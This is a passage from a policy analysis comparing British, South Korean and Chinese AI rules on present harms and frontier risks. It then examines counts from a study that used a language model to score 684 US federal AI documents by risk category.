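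British strategy therefore added frontier risks to present harms but treated them differently in law. Britain addresses deepfakes and online safety with criminal offences and fines, while for frontier models it relies on a well-funded institute that depends on companies' cooperation. No new AI statute covers bias, and the institute no longer studies it.

### South Korea's single statute

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills and took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, but it also contains present-harm and frontier-risk provisions.

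| Subject | High-impact AI | Very large models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as hiring, lending and health care | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet tests of how advanced and risky they are |
| Main duties | Manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents |
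| Official oversight | The science ministry can investigate and order corrections | Same, and companies must send the ministry their results |
| Effects on basic rights | Companies should try to assess them | No separate duty |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for instance, must plan for the risk of unfair results and have a person supervise the system. It must also be able to explain the main criteria behind a ranking, as far as the technology allows. Companies must also tell users when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and clearly label realistic deepfakes.

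South Korea's frontier-risk rules for very large models would apply to few companies, if any. They use the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53, but extra tests narrow their scope. When the Act took effect, Korean officials acknowledged that no existing model anywhere met all the conditions.

The penalties are low for both kinds of risk, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, disobeys an order to correct or stop a breach, or does business from abroad without appointing a required local representative. A company that neglects human oversight of its hiring software, or a developer that fails to assess a very large model, therefore risks no fine under the Act until it also disobeys an order. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing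 fines.

A parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier South Korean AI bill in February 2023, before the alarm over extinction. That bill had rules on high-risk uses but none for very large models. It would also have established a principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them afterwards, to which human-rights groups objected. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The 2024 Act dropped that principle, kept rules on sensitive uses and added rules for very large models. The new rules therefore supplemented the present-harm rules instead of replacing them, although low fines make both weak.

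Korean civil-society groups still think the Act does too little for people harmed by AI. They point out that it bans no uses of AI, and that the "users" it protects are often the hospitals, banks and employers that buy a system, not the patients and applicants it is used to assess. The frontier rules probably did not cause this serious gap, since they apply to no existing model. The emphasis on promoting industry is a better explanation.

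Other Korean laws fill part of the gap. Since March 2024, the data-protection law has given people the right to refuse some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, or to ask for an explanation. In September 2024, three months before the Basic Act passed, the Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison.

### China's binding rules and voluntary framework

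China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has issued rules on particular technologies jointly with other ministries. The country has no general AI law like South Korea's. The first three sets of rules in the table were in force before the Bletchley summit.

| Instrument | In force or published | Main contents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Option to turn off personal recommendations; limits on unfair pricing; protection for platform workers | Yes |
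| Rules on "deep synthesis", including deepfakes | January 2023 | Labels; consent before editing someone's face or voice | Yes |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Political content, discrimination, privacy and training data | Yes |
| Rules on labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden marks in files | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; second version September 2025 | Present harms, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | No |

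China's rules on recommendation algorithms are unusually specific about work and prices. A shopping site may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably more than others. A food-delivery platform must protect its couriers' rights when software assigns their orders and sets their pay and hours. Few American state laws on AI cover either subject.

Chinese content rules also serve censorship. The measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that might undermine state power, and the same article requires them to prevent discrimination. The parts of these instruments on discrimination, privacy, pricing and impersonation count as present-harm provisions, but a rule against criticising the government does not, because it does not protect anyone from AI.

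China's measures on generative AI became weaker during drafting. The draft of April 2023 would have required providers to ensure that their training data were accurate and objective. The final version, published that July, only requires them to take effective measures to improve data quality, and it exempts systems that a company does not offer to the public in China. Companies and legal scholars had warned that the draft would be very hard to comply with, and officials added encouraging innovation to the measures' aims. Officials did not replace the provisions they removed with any on frontier risk.

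A Chinese standards committee on cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The first version already mentioned future systems that might copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. The second version makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle and covers the risk that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers effects on employment and people's emotional dependence on AI, so the framework's coverage of both catastrophic risks and present harms grew.

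The framework advises developers and users but creates no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but also places no specific duties on frontier developers. China continued to add binding rules on present harms after the first framework appeared, including the labelling rules of 2025. In December 2025 the regulator also proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require a person to take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide.

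China thus added frontier risks to its policy, but in a weaker legal form than its rules on present harms. A service that leaves the required label off an AI-generated video breaks a binding rule. The framework only advises developers to test their models for loss of control, and it gives nobody the power to punish those that don't.

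## Counts across 684 US federal documents

A count across a large collection of documents leaves less room to pick examples that fit a conclusion, such as the EU's code of practice to show crowding out or South Korea's AI Basic Act to show addition. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, which researchers from MIT and elsewhere published in September 2026, covers 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

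By this count, federal documents mention privacy more often than any frontier risk, but mention discrimination less often than dangerous AI capabilities. The figures are six-year totals, so they cannot show whether attention to one risk fell as attention to another rose.

### How a document gets its score

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of CSET. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive is meant to hold every federal law and regulation proposed or enacted since 2020, and every executive order, that directly and substantively concerns AI. It includes other agency documents only if they are of major interest.

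A separate team at MIT scores these documents for the risks they cover, using the 24 categories in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). This catalogue has since grown to 1,725 risks, and the study of state committee reports also used it. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot with more than 950 documents. The work expanded to more than 1,000 documents in April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

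A language model does the reading. It gives each document one of three scores for each risk:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk
- 2 for a brief mention of no more than a few sentences, without specific safeguards
- 3 for clear procedures or safeguards, usually at least a paragraph long

A bill that only mentions in its preamble that hiring software can discriminate would score 2 for discrimination. If it also set out how employers must test the software, it would score 3.

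CSET reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are very few for 24 categories. Only 5.6% of the federal documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, so six drawn at random would contain an average of 0.34 examples (6 × 0.056). The comparison may show that the model reads policy documents sensibly, but it can hardly show how well the model recognises the rarer risks.

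### How often each risk appears

The model found unfair discrimination in 87 of the 684 documents, or 12.7%. The table gives the corresponding percentages for other risks, using the federal study's names for them. The last column shows depth, the researchers' term for the share of documents mentioning a risk that discuss it in detail.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Documents treating it in detail | Depth |
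|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 | 38.1% |
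| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |

Discrimination and weapons have almost the same depth, so federal documents that mention discrimination are about as likely to propose something specific as those that mention weapons. If one more of the 87 documents on discrimination were detailed, its depth would be 43.7%, higher than that of weapons. More than half of the documents on each topic mention it only briefly.

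Different rows of this table support different sides. A critic of the frontier agenda could point out that dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents, discrimination in 87 and jobs in 36. A defender could reply that privacy appears in nearly five times as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals. Jobs and AI pursuing its own goals are about equally rare, which counts against the idea that fear of losing control of AI displaced concern about job loss. The researchers suggest that social and economic risks get little coverage because they involve values and the distribution of wealth, on which the people concerned find it hard to agree.

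The frontier-risk rows also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the same categories, explains that the weapons category covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what a system can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own aims or an accident. A document about AI that helps someone make a pathogen could belong in both, so adding 112 and 123 may count it twice. Between 123 and 235 documents, or 18.0% to 34.4% of the total, mention at least one of the two.

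Not everything in the weapons category concerns frontier models, either. The definition includes autonomous weapons and cheaper malware, so a demand that the Pentagon assess the threat from drone swarms could count even if the drones run on simple software.

### Fraud and weapons may have changed places

The labels on two rows of the table, fraud and cyberattacks, may be swapped. In the catalogue by Slattery and colleagues, category 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and category 4.3 is fraud. The federal study reverses the names but keeps the definitions in the catalogue's order, so in its appendix the definition under "fraud" describes malware and biological weapons, and the one under "cyberattacks" describes scams, blackmail and fake sexual images.

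It seems more likely than not that the language model scored documents by number and definition, and that somebody later attached the wrong names. If so, 160 documents mention weapons and only 112 mention fraud. A high count for weapons would be unsurprising, since 415 of the 684 documents mention national security. But the study does not establish whether the names were wrong.

The correction would matter in the dispute over crowding out because it would widen the lead of frontier risks in mentions and give discrimination a small lead in detail. The share of documents mentioning weapons and cyberattacks would rise from 16.4% to 23.4%, nearly twice the share for discrimination. Their depth would fall to 38.8%, below the 42.5% for discrimination.

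### The categories at the top

None of the four most common categories is clearly either a catastrophic risk or a present harm. The most common, weaknesses that let attackers break into AI systems, appears in 332 documents. Governance failure appears in 267, AI that works unreliably in 261, and the danger that competition leads developers to release unsafe systems in 251.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, a page about the wider archive, describes the most covered risks as "model safety" and suggests that legislators put this ahead of "human centered risks". Model safety here mainly means security and reliability, such as protecting a hospital's diagnostic software from hackers or making sure that it works, rather than preventing catastrophe. The finding is therefore different from the critics' complaint, though the two sound alike. Privacy is also among the page's five most covered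 risks.

The page also warns that the language model's understanding of governance failure "is not correct enough" to support the conclusion that this risk is among the most covered. The category should include only documents that discuss how oversight might fail, but most policy documents discuss oversight in some way, and the model evidently has trouble telling the difference. The federal study, published later, still lists governance failure among its four most mentioned risks, at 39.0% of documents, but that figure is best ignored.

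The competition category may have a similar problem, because federal documents often mention rivalry with China as a reason to build AI faster, which is close to the opposite of warning that racing is dangerous. Fewer than a fifth of the 251 documents treat the danger in detail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has not warned about this category specifically, but it says that the model generally overstates coverage when a document uses governance language, and that scores indicate broad patterns rather than precise measurements. A systematic check of the classifications was still under way when the initiative described its March 2026 snapshot.

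Discrimination and weapons are more concrete subjects, so the error in their counts is probably smaller. A difference of a few documents would still be weak grounds for an argument.

### One document, one vote

The count gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as a statute, and a single paragraph the same weight as Biden's executive order. AGORA records whether each document is proposed, enacted or defunct, but the federal study selected documents by authority, jurisdiction and date and did not separate them by status. Revoked orders therefore stay in the total, so Trump's repeal of Biden's order would not change any figure in the table.

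The archive also divides large laws on many subjects into separate documents. This helps readers find the AI section of a defence act, but it gives defence more weight in any total. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* looks at the 147 texts in the archive that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from the annual defence authorization acts, which set military policy and spending limits. The five acts passed in that period supplied about 22 documents each on average. The other 36 texts come from 19 laws, or about two each.

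AGORA omits older general laws. It would include a federal guide to applying the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to biased software, but it does not include the Act itself or the laws against credit discrimination and ordinary fraud. This omission affects present harms such as discrimination more than the dangers of frontier models, because decades of general law address the former and very little addresses the latter. A low count for discrimination could mean that lawmakers neglected it or that they thought an existing law already covered it.

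The experts surveyed for the Delphi study rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. The researchers call this the widest gap between vulnerability and coverage for any sector, but they point out that laws not included in AGORA already regulate finance heavily.

The same omission hides losses of protection. Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability is probably not in the archive, because it dealt with discrimination law in general. The count of AI documents could therefore stay the same while people's actual protection weakens.

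### What Congress had enacted by March 2025

Counting only enacted texts leaves out bills that never became law. In the second part of its analysis, Emerging Technology Observatory sorted the 147 enacted texts by AGORA's own labels, which differ from MIT's 24 categories. Most of the texts order studies and assessments, support research and training, or bring officials and companies together. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems.

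Security was the most common risk in these texts, followed by reliability and safety. The most common harms were to health or safety, to people's rights and to infrastructure. About twice as many texts dealt with a risky feature of AI, such as insecurity or bias, as with a resulting harm.

The present-harm items were modest. One section of the defence act for 2021 directed the Pentagon to study the exploitation of service members' personal information and the deceptive targeting of their families online. The IOGAN Act directed the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting manipulated images and other content. Neither gives victims a legal remedy. The Take It Down Act, which imposes duties on platforms, came two months after the sample ends.

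By early 2025, Congress had enacted few binding AI-specific protections against present harms, so frontier-risk provisions had little to remove from federal statutes. They could still have crowded out new protections by keeping them from passing, but a list of enacted texts would not show that.

### Two tests nobody seems to have run

A breakdown by year would be much more useful than a total. If alarm about catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination, the share of new documents mentioning discrimination should have fallen after the spring of 2023 while the share mentioning frontier risks rose. If the fall began only in January 2025, the change of president would be the more likely cause.

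The federal study does not break down risk coverage by year, and neither do the MIT project's ready-made charts, which divide documents by issuing authority, jurisdiction and legal status. The closest evidence is a remark by Emerging Technology Observatory that the defence act for fiscal year 2023 supplied the largest share of AI texts. Congress passed that act in December 2022, before the alarm over extinction, but the remark covers all AI texts, regardless of which risks they mention.

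The test is feasible because AGORA records when each document was proposed and when its status last changed. The proposal date is the better one to use because some enacted texts took more than a year to pass, one of them 664 days, so a 2024 law may reflect the worries of 2022. The test would need both counts and shares. If 20 out of 100 bills mentioned discrimination one year and 30 out of 200 did the next, the share would fall from 20% to 15% even though lawmakers had written more such bills.

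The other test is whether the same documents mention both kinds of risk. The study reports how often each risk appears with each economic sector, but not how often two risks appear together. If mentions of discrimination and weapons were independent of each other, about 14 documents would mention both based on the printed figures (87 × 112 ÷ 684 = 14.2), or about 20 based on the corrected figure of 160 for weapons.

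A much higher number would suggest that federal officials and legislators tend to take up the two subjects together, as Biden's order did. A much lower number would be harder to interpret because the archive contains so many defence texts. Someone drafting a section on missile defence has no reason to mention biased hiring software, so few texts could cover both risks even if neither had ever displaced the other. A better test would leave out the defence acts and compare bills on AI in general, where a drafter could have included both.

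The corpus also ends on 20 January 2026, more than four months before Trump's order on frontier models and the Great American AI Act, and six months before the FRONTIER Act. These figures therefore cannot show whether frontier-risk proposals have since begun to displace others in Congress.
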